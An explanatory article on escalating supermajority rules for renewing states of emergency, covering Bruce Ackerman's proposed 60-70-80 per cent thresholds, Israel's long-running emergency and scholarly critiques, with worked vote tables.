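# Escalating supermajority requirements for renewing states of emergency

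## States of emergency, renewal votes and kinds of majority

An escalating supermajority rule is a constitutional device for ending states of emergency. A legislature can approve emergency powers by a simple majority at first, but later renewals need a larger majority than earlier ones, and if the government cannot get the votes, the emergency lapses. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with the threshold rising from a bare majority to 60, then 70, then 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution raises the threshold only once, from a majority of members to 60 per cent.

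### Emergency powers and who grants them

A state of emergency is a legal condition in which a government holds powers that it lacks in ordinary times. It begins when the head of state, the cabinet or the legislature, depending on the country, declares it in response to a war, an uprising, a natural disaster or an epidemic. The government can then do things that a court would otherwise strike down.

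Most democratic constitutions provide for states of emergency. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from an intergovernmental body that advises countries on drafting constitutions, describes the usual powers. The government may limit or suspend constitutional rights, though usually not all of them. It may also make decisions centrally that would normally need the agreement of other institutions. Some constitutions let it postpone elections.

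Constitutions differ on whether the legislature must approve a declaration of emergency. *State of Emergency* (2011), by ConstitutionMaking.org, a project that compares constitutional texts, covers 522 constitutions that mention emergencies. Many of these must be defunct, since there are only about 200 countries. In 27 per cent of them the first chamber of the legislature had to approve a declaration, in 15 per cent both chambers did, and in 6 per cent the cabinet's approval was enough. In another 49 per cent, nobody had to approve the declaration or the text did not specify who should. These figures concern the first declaration and not its renewal, but they give a rough idea of how many countries would have to introduce a legislative vote before they could raise its threshold.

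Israel is a useful example, partly because its emergency has lasted so long. It has a set of Basic Laws rather than a single constitutional document, and the Constitute Project's *Israel 1958 (rev. 2013)* collects them in English. The Knesset, the 120-member parliament, can declare an emergency on its own initiative or at the government's request. The government can then issue emergency regulations that change or suspend ordinary statutes and raise taxes. Each regulation expires after three months unless the Knesset extends it by law.

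Emergency regulations cannot close the courts to people, punish acts retroactively or infringe human dignity. They can restrict personal liberty, privacy, property and the freedom to leave the country, but only for a proper purpose and only as far and as long as necessary. According to JNS's *Israel's state of emergency extended for a year*, the powers include detention without trial, and in 2020 the government used emergency orders to track mobile phones and slow the spread of COVID-19. Adalah, an advocacy group that opposes the emergency, objected in its statement *Knesset again extends official state of emergency* (2020) to this kind of use, in which a declaration ostensibly about security provides the legal basis for handling a civilian problem.

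### Emergencies that lapse and emergencies that do not

Under one design, a state of emergency lasts until someone with the authority to end it does so. Under a second, it expires on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it, so the government must seek approval for each extension. Sri Lanka's parliament, for instance, voted in June 2026 to extend a public emergency by one month (Hiru News, *Parliament extends public emergency by one month with 128 votes*, 2026). The United States has a hybrid in which emergencies expire after a year but the president can renew them alone. An escalating supermajority rule belongs to the second design because it requires a renewal vote.

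An expiry date does not guarantee that emergency powers will end once the danger has passed, because elected representatives may keep renewing them. Israel's state of emergency has continued both with and without an expiry date. The Provisional State Council, the new state's first legislature, declared it in May 1948 under an ordinance that set no limit on its length. The present Basic Law caps each declaration at one year, but the Knesset may renew the declaration any number of times by an ordinary majority, and it has always done so.

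Few Knesset members vote on renewing the state of emergency. In May 2004 the renewal passed by 20 votes to 3, as OODA Loop (2004) reported. In December 2024, during a war, it passed by 29 votes to 7, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset votes to extend state of emergency for another year*. Two members abstained and 82 were absent. In November 2026, shortly after a general election, eight members, under 7 per cent of the chamber, voted to renew the emergency until the following March and one voted against, according to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency*.

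These votes have had some effect. In 2004 the government asked for a year and a Knesset panel gave it six months, on the condition that 12 regulations with no bearing on security come before the Knesset as separate laws in the meantime. But Harkov's *Knesset extends 65-year-long national state of emergency* reports that at a later five-month renewal, 65 years into the emergency, the Speaker, Yuli Edelstein, was still asking ministries to write ordinary laws to replace the parts least connected with emergencies. Legislators who were uneasy about the emergency got shorter extensions, but the Knesset kept renewing it.

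Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, argues that constitutions take far more care over how emergencies begin than over how they end, and calls the result an "exit problem". Israel keeps renewing its state of emergency partly because various laws and orders are valid only while one exists. A member who votes against renewal is therefore also voting to end those laws, some of which may have no replacement ready. Each renewal gives officials another year to rely on them. This process, by which emergency powers come to be accepted as an ordinary way of governing, is usually called normalisation.

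Israel is an imperfect test because it has fought several wars since 1948, and many members who voted for renewal presumably believed that the emergency was real. But its record does show that a compulsory vote can become routine when a simple majority is enough to win it. Ackerman saw the same danger in the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He wanted governments to have effective powers in the short term, but warned that emergency measures tend to outlive the need for them and that politicians can use a moment of panic to impose lasting restrictions. A rising threshold is meant to keep the early vote easy while making it harder to win later renewals that might otherwise become routine.

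### Four ways to count a majority

How an assembly counts votes matters as much as how often it votes, and the word "majority" covers several different rules.

The loosest kind of majority is a **majority of those voting**, which requires only more votes for than against, regardless of turnout. This is the Knesset's normal rule. The Knesset has no quorum and doesn't count abstentions, so it can renew a national emergency by 8 votes to 1.

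A **majority of members** means more than half of all seats, which is 61 in the Knesset. Absences and abstentions therefore have the same effect as votes against. The Basic Laws require this majority for the Knesset to dissolve itself early and for one emergency vote. If the government thinks the danger is too urgent to wait for the Knesset, it can declare an emergency itself, but the declaration expires after seven days unless a majority of members approves it.

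Oddly, the Knesset needs 61 votes to confirm an urgent declaration in its first week, but no minimum number of votes to renew a declaration that dates from 1948. An escalating rule would instead require more votes for later renewals than for the first confirmation.

The 29 votes in 2024 and the 8 in 2026 both fell short of 61, a majority of all members. The emergency might still have been renewed if that majority had been required, because members stay away from votes whose outcome they already know, and a government with a working majority could have called its supporters in. The requirement would have made them attend, but it is much less certain that it would have made any of them reconsider.

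A **fixed supermajority rule** requires the same enlarged majority at every vote. The Knesset, for example, can postpone elections by extending its own term only if two-thirds of its members (80 of 120) vote in favour. Applied to emergencies, such a rule makes the first vote, perhaps taken within days of an attack, as hard to win as the tenth. An **escalating supermajority rule** starts with a lower threshold and raises it with successive renewals, so a government with a narrow majority can act at once but cannot continue for long on that majority alone.

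A supermajority rule must also specify whether its percentage is of votes cast or of all members. In the Sri Lankan vote of June 2026, 135 members voted for the extension and 7 against. The 135 votes were 95 per cent of the votes cast but exactly 60 per cent of the parliament's 225 seats. Under a rule that required 60 per cent of all members, the extension would have passed, but one more absence on the government's side would have defeated it.

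Suppose a chamber has 100 seats, 10 members are absent and the other 90 all vote. A majority of those voting is 46. The other thresholds below are shares of all 100 seats, so the absences do not lower them. The last column uses Ackerman's percentages to show which stage an emergency would reach if the same members voted the same way every time.

| Votes for and against | Majority of those voting (46) | Majority of members (51) | Fixed two-thirds of members (67) | Escalating rule (51, then 60, 70, 80) |
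|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48–42 | passes | fails | fails | fails at the first vote |
| 55–35 | passes | passes | fails | passes the first vote, fails at 60 |
| 62–28 | passes | passes | fails | passes at 60, fails at 70 |
| 72–18 | passes | passes | passes | passes at 70, fails at 80 |
| 85–5 | passes | passes | passes | passes at every stage |

The 48–42 vote is the most common kind of government victory, but it passes only under the loosest rule. The 72–18 vote shows why the denominator matters. Seventy-two is exactly four-fifths of the 90 votes cast, so the emergency would continue if the rule required 80 per cent of those voting, but would end if it required 80 per cent of all members. The government would then be eight votes short, with ten members absent.

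### Blocking minorities

A blocking minority is the smallest group of legislators whose refusal to vote for a renewal defeats it. Its size is the number of seats minus the number of votes needed, plus one. If a renewal needs 60 votes in a 100-seat legislature, blocking it takes 41 legislators, because 40 would still leave the 60 votes needed to pass it.

| Threshold, as a share of all members | Votes needed, 100 seats | Blocking minority, 100 seats | Votes needed, 120 seats | Blocking minority, 120 seats |
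|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of members | 51 | 50 | 61 | 60 |
| 60 per cent | 60 | 41 | 72 | 49 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 | 80 | 41 |
| 70 per cent | 70 | 31 | 84 | 37 |
| 80 per cent | 80 | 21 | 96 | 25 |

In the first row, it takes half the chamber to block renewal, which is unremarkable because a government that cannot win over more than half the members would struggle to pass most things under that rule. By the last row, 21 members out of 100 can end an emergency that the other 79 want to keep. In many parliaments, one medium-sized party holds that share of the seats. The government must then either let its emergency powers lapse or persuade members who have no stake in its success and can demand concessions in return.

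When the threshold is a share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against renewal. In the 100-seat chamber with 10 members absent, the 80 per cent stage needs the votes of 80 of the 90 members present, so 11 opponents can block renewal. Illness, travel or a boycott can therefore decide a late-stage renewal, and members may find it hard to reach the chamber during an emergency.

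The last two columns are for a chamber the size of the Knesset. The seven members who voted against renewal in December 2024 were far too few to block it at any of these thresholds. Together with the two who abstained and the 82 who were absent, they would have been more than enough to block it at all of them. Under an escalating rule, the outcome would have depended on how many of the 82 absent members the government could bring in to vote yes.

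## Ackerman's proposal: how the rising thresholds work

Ackerman designed his rule for one kind of emergency, the months after a large terrorist attack on a stable democracy. The thresholds and most of the related rules follow from his view of why a government needs extra powers then.

### Reassurance and the second strike

Lawyers have traditionally justified emergency powers by pointing to a threat to the state's existence, such as an invasion or a conspiracy to overthrow the government. Ackerman calls this the existential rationale. It makes strict limits seem dispensable, because nobody can foresee what a government will need to survive, and if the government falls, the constitution falls too. Article 16 of the French constitution accordingly lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, for as long as he thinks fit.

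Ackerman considers terrorism a different problem because terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people but could not then govern. Even if they destroyed much of Washington or New York, they would have no administration or police force to replace what survived. But the attack would badly damage the public's confidence that the state can protect it. He argues that the government therefore needs temporary powers to show frightened citizens that it is in control and to prevent a second strike. He calls this the reassurance rationale.

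Because the state will survive, its conduct in later years matters a great deal. Ackerman therefore worries more about a government that is too strong in the long run than about one that is too weak in the first weeks.

He mainly has in mind letting the security services detain suspects for 45 to 60 days on weaker evidence than the criminal law normally requires. David Cole, a legal scholar who responded to the essay, objected that this meant locking people up to make a panicked public feel better. Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, answered that Cole had ignored the risk of a second strike. A major attack takes the security services by surprise, so at first they cannot tell which of their many suspects belong to the group responsible. A group that can organise one such attack has probably prepared others before the country goes on alert. Detaining everyone on a watch list for a few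 weeks would catch many innocent people, but it might also catch the few organisers the next attack depends on.

Ackerman compares mass detention with quarantine. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory and takes 60 days to show up in tests. Each person living nearby is very unlikely to be infected, but most people would accept a quarantine if the authorities treated the residents decently and covered their losses. The comparison holds only if mass detention disrupts plots, and his evidence for that is thin. He relies mainly on research suggesting that arresting a few key members can destroy a Mafia network. He also notes that American intelligence officials reportedly expected another strike soon after September 11, and that it never came. Cole pointed to earlier American round-ups, including the internment of Japanese Americans, as evidence against such sweeps.

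Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, constitutional scholars who also replied to Ackerman, questioned whether reassuring the public is the right aim. They argued that when people have good reason to be alarmed, their alarm puts useful pressure on politicians to deal with the causes, and a responsible government has no interest in calming them more than the facts justify. Ackerman replied that just after a major attack nobody knows the odds of another, so the public cannot match its fear to the risk, and demagogues can exploit the panic in the meantime.

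The reassurance rationale also limits when the rule applies. Ackerman has rare attacks in mind, and doubts that any legal structure could protect civil liberties through years of constant violence. He leaves open whether the thresholds should also rise in wartime. He prefers separate rules for different kinds of emergency, as in Canada's Emergencies Act, which distinguishes natural disasters, threats to public order, international crises and wars.

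### What can start an emergency

A government could declare an emergency only after a major attack. Ackerman rejects the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services always report serious threats and mark the reports top secret. A president or prime minister could cite a danger at almost any time, and outsiders could not check it. In his reply to critics, he gives the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who declared an emergency in the 1970s after a court found her guilty of electoral wrongdoing.

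Some colleagues suggested a numerical test for declaring an emergency, such as a thousand deaths, but Ackerman preferred to leave the decision to political judgement. His model clause allows a declaration only after an attack that kills large numbers of civilians and threatens more attacks on a large scale. A president who interpreted this too broadly would have to defend the declaration to the legislature within days.

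Under this trigger, a government that uncovered a plot the day before the attack could not declare an emergency, even though detaining suspects might prevent a first strike as well as a second. Ackerman answers that ordinary law can manage public anxiety until an attack happens. This addresses panic but does much less for the aim of preventing attacks.

### The timetable

After an attack, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for two weeks at most if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless the legislature approved it by a simple majority, which would extend it for two or three months. Each renewal after that would last two months. The first would need 60 per cent, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

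Suppose terrorists attack an American city on 1 March 2027, while Congress is in session, and the president declares an emergency the same day. The table assumes that the first approval lasts two months, that every seat is filled and that the percentages are shares of all members.

| Deadline for the vote | Share needed | House (435 seats) | Senate (100 seats) | Approval lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
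| 8 March 2027 | Simple majority | 218 | 51 | 8 May 2027 |
| 8 May 2027 | 60 per cent | 261 | 60 | 8 July 2027 |
| 8 July 2027 | 70 per cent | 305 | 70 | 8 September 2027 |
| 8 September 2027 | 80 per cent | 348 | 80 | 8 November 2027 |
| 8 November 2027, then every two months | 80 per cent | 348 | 80 | Two months after each vote |

If the first approval lasted three months, the dates that follow would all be one month later. Both chambers would have to approve each renewal, so 21 senators could end an emergency that the entire House wanted to continue.

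Ackerman predicts that, except in the most awful circumstances, emergencies would end within six or eight months. On the dates above, Congress would therefore refuse the first or second renewal that requires 80 per cent. He sets no final limit, so a large enough majority could renew an emergency indefinitely.

Ackerman deliberately sets no final limit on how long an emergency can last. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and a single extension of 60, after which the emergency must end regardless of circumstances. He thinks a law that ignores events in this way tempts governments to break it. He admires the Roman Republic's dictators, who held office for six months without renewal and, in some three hundred years, never overstayed. But the Romans had to give power to someone other than their usual leaders, and he doubts that a modern democracy would want to replace its president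 or prime minister during a crisis.

The rule also ends an emergency if Congress does nothing. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 instructed each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. By 2004, according to Ackerman, neither house had ever done so, and the emergencies had continued. Under his rule, a president who wanted to keep emergency powers would have to press Congress for a vote.

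Each vote would cover all the emergency powers together. Cole objected that some powers might need longer than others. A system of checkpoints around reservoirs, for example, could take months to build and then go to waste if Congress ended the emergency after two months. Ackerman accepts this drawback because, if members could extend some powers and drop others, voters would struggle to tell who was responsible for what, and agencies could lobby quietly to keep the powers they liked.

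### Members or votes cast

Ackerman never says whether his percentages are of all members or of votes cast. His imaginary Senate votes, 79–21 and 75–25, include every senator and so fit either reading. The omission matters more here than in ordinary legislation, because an attack severe enough to justify an emergency might also kill legislators or keep them from attending.

Suppose 35 of the 435 seats in the House are vacant after the attack and another 20 members cannot get to Washington. The remaining 380 all vote. At the 80 per cent stage, a renewal would need 348 votes if the percentage applied to all seats, 320 if it applied to living members and 304 if it applied to votes cast. It would take 33, 61 or 77 opponents, respectively, to defeat it. Ackerman recognises that an attack could leave a legislature without a quorum, and mentions Germany's solution, a joint committee that stands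 in for both chambers, but he does not connect this to the thresholds. A drafter would have to specify what the percentage applies to.

### When the emergency lapses

Ackerman imagines a popular president who gets 75 votes in the Senate when the law requires 80, tries to continue the emergency anyway, and tells the public that a small minority is sabotaging the national interest. Ackerman relies on the courts to resist. The judges would not need a complicated legal argument, because anyone could see that the vote had fallen short. The law would also order them to immediately start hearing habeas corpus petitions, in which prisoners ask a court to decide whether their detention is lawful. Officials all over the country would have to choose whether to obey the president or the judges. Ackerman hopes that this would deter most presidents, but he does not promise that the courts would win.

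Emergency detention would last at most 45 to 60 days for each person, even if the emergency continued for months. Prosecutors would then have to produce the evidence that ordinary law requires or release the detainee. The security services could not rearrest anyone released this way under emergency powers. They would have to compensate innocent detainees from their own budgets, which would give them a reason to find their mistakes quickly. Detainees would have regular access to lawyers, mainly to protect them from torture, which the law would ban without exception.

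### The step-down rule

A government that lost a renewal vote might declare a new emergency the next day and start again at a simple majority. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes in a two-sentence footnote that after an emergency expires, the majority needed for a new one should fall on the same schedule on which it rose.

Suppose the Senate votes 79–21 for renewal on 8 September 2027. That is one vote short of the required 80 per cent, so the emergency ends. A new emergency would then need 80 per cent in both chambers until 8 November 2027, 70 per cent until 8 January 2028, 60 per cent until 8 March 2028 and a simple majority after that. If terrorists struck again on 20 December 2027, the president would need the votes of 305 representatives and 70 senators, compared with 218 representatives and 51 senators if they struck on 20 March 2028.

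A shorter emergency would presumably have a shorter after-effect. If Congress had refused the renewal requiring 60 per cent on 8 May 2027, a new emergency would have needed a 60 per cent vote until 8 July and a simple majority from then on.

In the footnote, Ackerman doesn't explain whether an emergency approved at 70 per cent in December would need 80 per cent at its first renewal, or whether the president would again have a week to act alone. More seriously, he makes no exception for a genuine second attack, although he expects second attacks and built his case for emergency powers on preventing them. In the December example, 31 senators could deny the government emergency powers just after a new atrocity. If Congress rallies behind the president after any massive strike, as Ackerman predicts, 70 per cent would be easy to reach, and the rule would matter mainly when the new attack was small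 or the government was trying to revive the old emergency.

### What the opposition would know

The rising thresholds give the government a stronger motive for secrecy. A prime minister who needs only the governing party's votes can often keep them after newspapers report wrongful arrests, but one who needs 70 or 80 per cent of the vote must also win over opponents. Ackerman expects this to tempt the government to classify anything embarrassing.

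Ackerman would give opposition parties the chairs and a majority of the seats on the legislative committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would choose the one it objected to least. The executive would have to give these committees immediate access to all its documents. The committees would decide how much of this information to share with others, and would report to the whole legislature before each renewal vote, in secret session if necessary. Members could then repeat the main points in public when they defended their votes.

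This would be a large change for the United States, where the majority party controls every committee, but a smaller one elsewhere. In 2003 the German chancellor's party chaired only 9 of the 21 committees in the Bundestag, the lower house. In presidential systems, Ackerman defines the opposition as the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it has a majority in the legislature. A Republican majority in Congress would therefore run the committees under a Democratic president. He reasons that the president commands the security services and controls their secrets whichever party leads Congress.

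Ackerman found only one constitution, Ethiopia's, that dealt with secrecy during emergencies. It requires an inquiry board to publish, within a month, the names of everyone arrested under the emergency and the reasons for their arrest. He doubted Ethiopia's democratic credentials but thought the provision important enough to mention.

It is hard to know how well the committees would work. Ackerman expects them to hold back sensitive details because the government would otherwise accuse them of helping terrorists. Fear of that accusation could also discourage them from publishing evidence of abuse. They would also depend on officials to hand over the right files. Ackerman admits that the executive would have most of the bargaining power in disputes over access, and he would have judges intervene only when the executive abused that power.

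A ban on censorship would leave the opposition free to use what it learned. If the government could silence its critics during an emergency, they would want to end the emergency just to recover their right to speak, whether or not the danger had passed. With their political rights secure, they could base their votes on the danger. In his reply to critics, Ackerman adds that the law should never let the government ban public gatherings or spread disinformation, since either power would weaken the political oversight his plan depends on.

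Ackerman is less definite about elections. He suggests that the legislature might postpone an election once, by six months, if 80 per cent agreed. Emergency authorities could not alter the basic laws that organise the legislature, the courts and the executive.

Once the emergency was over, the legislature would have to hold an inquest into how the government used its powers. An opposition member would chair the inquest, and the opposition would again hold a majority of the seats. The inquest would publish a report with recommendations within a year. Ackerman expects people whom the authorities mistreated to come forward at the hearings, which would create pressure to strengthen the protections before the next attack. Tribe and Gudridge had predicted that each new attack would instead weaken rights further.

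### Later versions of the numbers

Ackerman later wrote a book on the subject, *Before the Next Attack* (2006). He also restated the plan in an article for The American Prospect, a political magazine, before the congressional elections of November 2006. The article keeps the thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 per cent and the two-month renewals, but it sets the first approval at two months, where the essay had allowed two or three.

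The standard for detention changed more. In the 2004 essay, Ackerman wrote that the government could hold suspects without even reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the "probable cause" that American law normally requires for an arrest. After Cole's criticism, he insisted he had never meant to allow detention without any evidence. In The American Prospect, he asks Congress to authorise short detentions "on reasonable suspicion".

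Ackerman wrote in the article that he had "no stake" in the particular details of the timetable. In the original essay, he had already invited readers who found the schedule too fast to lengthen the periods, raise the thresholds more slowly or lower the final one. With three-month periods throughout, the first vote at 80 per cent in the example above would fall on 8 December 2027, three months later than in the table.

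## Why the threshold should rise: the argument and its premises

Ackerman's argument for the rising threshold is scattered across a few pages of his original essay. In order, its steps are roughly as follows.

1. The longer emergency powers last, the more harm they do, both to detainees and to the public's sense that such powers are exceptional.
2. The need for the powers usually falls as the attack recedes.
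3. A bare majority of legislators will often keep renewing them anyway.
4. A majority that has to keep growing is hard to hold together unless the need is plain.
5. A rising threshold will therefore end most emergencies that the country no longer needs and let the others continue.

The threshold should start low and rise because the need for emergency powers falls over time while the harm they do grows. In the first weeks, the powers are most useful and have done the least damage. Frequent votes are not enough because bare majorities tend to keep renewing the emergency.

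The argument depends most on the claim about growing majorities, because support must both fall below the threshold once the need for emergency powers has gone and stay above it while the need remains. Ackerman argues mainly for the first condition. The second depends on the opposition voting on the danger rather than on the concessions it can extract from the government.

### Harm that grows with time

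Ackerman argues that detaining a person without proper evidence is a greater wrong the longer it lasts, because six months or a year in detention disrupts a life far more than a week or a month. In his reply to critics, he adds that detainees gradually lose touch with their families, friends and employers.

This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't fit well with his own scheme. He would limit emergency detention to 45 to 60 days, so nobody would be held for six months however long the emergency lasted. A longer emergency would harm more people, but it wouldn't increase the harm to each person.

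The case for raising the threshold therefore rests more on public norms. Ackerman argues that each vote of approval, even after a serious debate, makes emergency powers seem a little more ordinary. He thinks frequent votes help by reminding everyone that the powers are provisional, but doubts they are enough. He has no measurements of this erosion of norms, and they would be difficult to get. Israel's renewals, with most of the Knesset absent, are at least consistent with it.

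Tribe and Gudridge (2004) pointed out in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that six months may already be too long. If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. Ackerman's example was four or five major attacks in half a century. At six to eight months each, the emergencies would take up between 4 and 7 per cent of that period. This is far less than Israel's permanent emergency, but it might be enough to make the powers familiar.

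Tribe and Gudridge also worry that once a special category called "emergency" exists, politicians will find it hard not to use it. They imagine an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people, and a suicide attack by isolated extremists that kills several thousand but leaves no perpetrators to catch. Most legislators might privately think that neither event called for mass detention, but few would want to tell the victims' families that their loss was not an emergency. Ackerman had used the line "If you build it, they will come" to raise the same danger himself.

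Tribe and Gudridge argued that after a few false alarms, the public might treat a declaration as it treated the colour-coded terrorism alerts of the time, as a "fairly empty political exercise". Ackerman replied that politicians could hardly become so casual about mass detention. Dragnets and curfews make enemies, and after 45 days the first detainees would come out and describe what had happened to them. Legislators would have to face these people before every renewal.

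This answers the worry about empty ritual better than the worry about overuse. Ackerman's requirement of a major attack should exclude the shopping mall case, but he largely leaves politicians to judge what counts as major. Their first vote needs only a simple majority, and they take it when the fear of looking soft is strongest. If they declare too many emergencies, a rising threshold can shorten each one but not prevent it.

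### Need that falls with time

The security services' early confusion about their suspects should clear within weeks. Ackerman thinks that if they still cannot show probable cause after 45 days, there is almost certainly none to show. He expects public fear to subside too, because people can judge the risk more sensibly as time passes without another attack.

Tribe and Gudridge doubt that the danger falls in the months after an attack. They accept that terrorists may launch several coordinated attacks within hours of each other, but see no reason to expect another in the following months more than at any other time. In the almost three years since September 11, the attacks they had seen outside Israel were either nearly simultaneous or far apart. They suspect that terrorists prefer to strike when people are least on guard. If extra surveillance and detention can prevent attacks, they argue,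 a government should want those powers on September 10 even more than on September 12. Much of the effective work is probably dull and continuous, such as collating information properly. They conclude that Ackerman's regime is "broad where it needs to be narrow" and that its powers run out too soon.

Ackerman cites Ramzi Yousef as evidence that terrorists plan attacks in series. Yousef organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and apparently meant to follow it by bombing eleven airliners at once. One example does not establish a pattern, but three years of attacks are not much evidence against one either.

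Ackerman addressed the breadth of the powers by going through a list of measures that Tribe and Gudridge had said fell outside his scheme. He thought curfews, evacuations, tighter border controls and restrictions on access to sensitive sites plainly belonged in an emergency law. He called new forms of surveillance a hard case that needed more technical expertise than he had. One difficulty, which David Cole had raised, is that people who expect the next emergency to expose their private lives may change their behavior long before it comes.

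The idea that need falls over time fits checkpoints around reservoirs fairly well, but not surveillance. If a power is useful every day, the legislature should probably either grant it permanently in a narrow form or refuse it. A vote every two months with a rising threshold is a poor way to control it. Tribe and Gudridge's objection therefore narrows the range of powers that the rule suits, but it leaves the case for applying the rule to mass detention mostly intact.

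Legislators may also still feel there is an emergency after the danger has passed. In *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, a comment on Ackerman's later book, Minow (2006) argues that American politics after 2001 showed no sign of the calming effect Ackerman had expected. Her main evidence is the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law Congress rushed through after September 11. Some of its most intrusive provisions were set to expire after four years. In 2004, Ackerman hoped that when these came up for review, Congress might move many of them into a law that operated only during emergencies. Minow reports that Congress instead made all but two of them permanent in March 2006 and expanded the government's surveillance powers.

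### Bare majorities and the incentive to renew

The PATRIOT Act's history weakens the claim that the felt need for extra powers fades, but it supports the claim that a bare majority will keep renewing them. Cole had similarly argued that Congress generally rallies round the president and gives him what he asks for. Ackerman agreed that this was broadly true, especially just after a crisis, and took it as a reason to write stricter rules in advance, while people were calm.

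The governing party may also want to renew for its own electoral gain. Ackerman calls a state of emergency a wonderful electioneering tool, because the party in power can tell voters that changing leaders would mean giving in to the terrorists. If renewal needs opposition votes, the party can less easily claim that it alone can save the country, since its opponents are visibly helping to sustain the emergency.

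This effect would begin only with the first vote that the governing party could not win alone. On Ackerman's timetable, a party with 55 per cent of the seats would need help after two or three months, and a party with 65 per cent two months after that. The governing party could still use the emergency to its advantage in an election held a few weeks after the attack.

Ackerman also expects the rule to give unpopular groups some protection. Each wave of terrorism produces a stereotype of the terrorist, and people who fit it suffer most of the wrongful arrests. A government can ignore their complaints if it needs only its own party's votes, but it may have to listen to legislators who represent them if it needs 80 per cent. In 2004 he thought this check would be fairly weak in the United States and stronger in Europe, with its larger Arab and Muslim populations. It would work only where such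 a community had real influence over some legislators and enough others already opposed renewal for those few votes to matter.

From the first day, a president who will soon need 60 per cent of the legislature, and then 70, to renew the emergency also has a reason to stop officials from acting without restraint and angering the public. Ackerman concludes that the rule would make emergencies milder as well as shorter.

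The president might prefer to hide the abuses, which is why Ackerman gives the opposition control of the oversight committees. Another weakness is that the need for future votes restrains a president only while there is some chance of winning them. If Ackerman is right that 80 per cent support will usually be out of reach, a president in the last two months before that vote might decide they had little to lose by using the powers fully. The remaining restraints would be the courts, the compensation payments and the inquest afterwards.

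### Large majorities and how they shrink

Ackerman argues that by the time the threshold reaches 80 per cent, everyone will recognise that this level of support cannot last. Modern societies are too divided to sustain it unless terrorists keep striking with devastating effect.

He also describes how an individual legislator might change sides. Just after the attack, a simple majority will almost certainly approve the emergency, so a legislator who has doubts can vote yes without affecting the result, which is the same at 75–25 as at 99–1. Voting yes also protects the legislator from later accusations of weakness. A few months later, the same legislator can point to two votes in favour, congratulate the president on getting the situation under control, and say it is time to return to normal. If the facts no longer fit the legal definition of an emergency, waverers have another respectable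 reason to vote no.

To show that Congress contains enough such people, Ackerman uses a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation. The ACLU rated members of the House of Representatives in the Congress that began in 2001 on 15 civil liberties issues. The table compares his figures with the size of the blocking minority at each stage of his rule, assuming that the percentages are of all 435 seats.

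| Minimum share of issues on which members sided with the ACLU | Number of members | Renewal threshold | Members needed to block renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 198 | – | – |
| 60 per cent | 176 | 60 per cent | 175 |
| 70 per cent | 150 | 70 per cent | 131 |
| 80 per cent | 115 | 80 per cent | 88 |

The two sets of percentages measure different things, but the numbers of members can be compared. The 115 most consistent civil libertarians could have blocked a renewal at the 80 per cent stage with 27 votes to spare. They would have needed 16 allies at the 70 per cent stage and 60 at the 60 per cent stage. In the Senate, where 41 members could block a renewal that needed 60 votes, 44 sided with the ACLU on at least three of five issues.

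So enough members had some sympathy for civil liberties, but it is much less clear whether they would have voted to end an emergency. One of the 15 issues was the PATRIOT Act, which passed by overwhelming margins, so many of the members with respectable scores must have supported it. Ackerman can reply that he expects such votes soon after an attack. But he needs evidence of how the same members would have voted on detention powers six months later, and the scorecard has no such vote. The scorecard is even less useful as a guide to Europe, where, as he notes, individual members have less freedom and party leaders would usually decide.

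Minow asks where minority legislators would suddenly find the courage they would need. When leaks exposed a secret domestic surveillance programme, the Democrats, then in opposition, resisted it only weakly, and the Republican senator Arlen Specter examined it at least as critically as they did.

This is a fair warning, but a minority behaves differently when its votes can decide the outcome. Under ordinary rules the Democrats could not have stopped the programme by voting against it, so they had less to gain from a fight. Ackerman says Congress's past performance is "no guide" for a similar reason, and admits he is "no prophet". He adds that if no significant minority of Americans will back representatives who defend civil liberties, no institution can save those liberties in the long run. The most important premise is therefore something of a bet on how legislators would behave under a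 rule that the United States has never had.

### Whether repeated votes distort judgement

The argument for the rule also depends on legislators thinking afresh at each renewal. Tribe and Gudridge question whether they will, using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on how groups make decisions. People who see their colleagues supporting a view may keep their doubts to themselves because they assume the others know more or fear for their own reputations. Groups that broadly agree also tend to become more extreme as they talk. Repeated discussion can make this worse, and so may a supermajority requirement. Tribe and Gudridge therefore fear that each vote would deepen the divisions in the legislature and lead undecided members to join the larger side. They present this as a possibility, and accept that Ackerman's rules for sharing information with the opposition might counteract it.

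Much of the research concerned juries, and Ackerman replied that legislators are not like jurors, who are novices shut in a room together. Politicians spend every day among competing interests and arguments, and when they pander, it is usually because they have decided it will benefit them.

Ackerman also appeals to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-thirds vote for overriding a presidential veto in *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting the proposed American constitution. Hamilton thought mistaken views were much less likely to win over two-thirds of both chambers than a bare majority. If supermajority rules caused stampedes, Ackerman says, they would make veto overrides and constitutional amendments more likely, and his critics should want those thresholds lowered. He adds that Sunstein's work on panic actually helps his case. Frightened people tend to ignore how unlikely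 a disaster is, so it helps if a minority with calmer constituents can stop an extension.

The comparison with vetoes is a good answer to the idea that a high threshold creates a large majority by itself. It is less useful for judging repeated votes, because Congress does not vote on the same override every two months. The two effects that Tribe and Gudridge describe could also have opposite results. Suppose the governing party has 55 of 100 seats and the first vote is 99–1. If doubters keep voting with the majority, support could stay above 80 and the emergency could outlast the danger. If the parties instead become more opposed to each other, the next vote could be 55–45, and the emergency would end at the 60 per cent stage even if the country still needed it.

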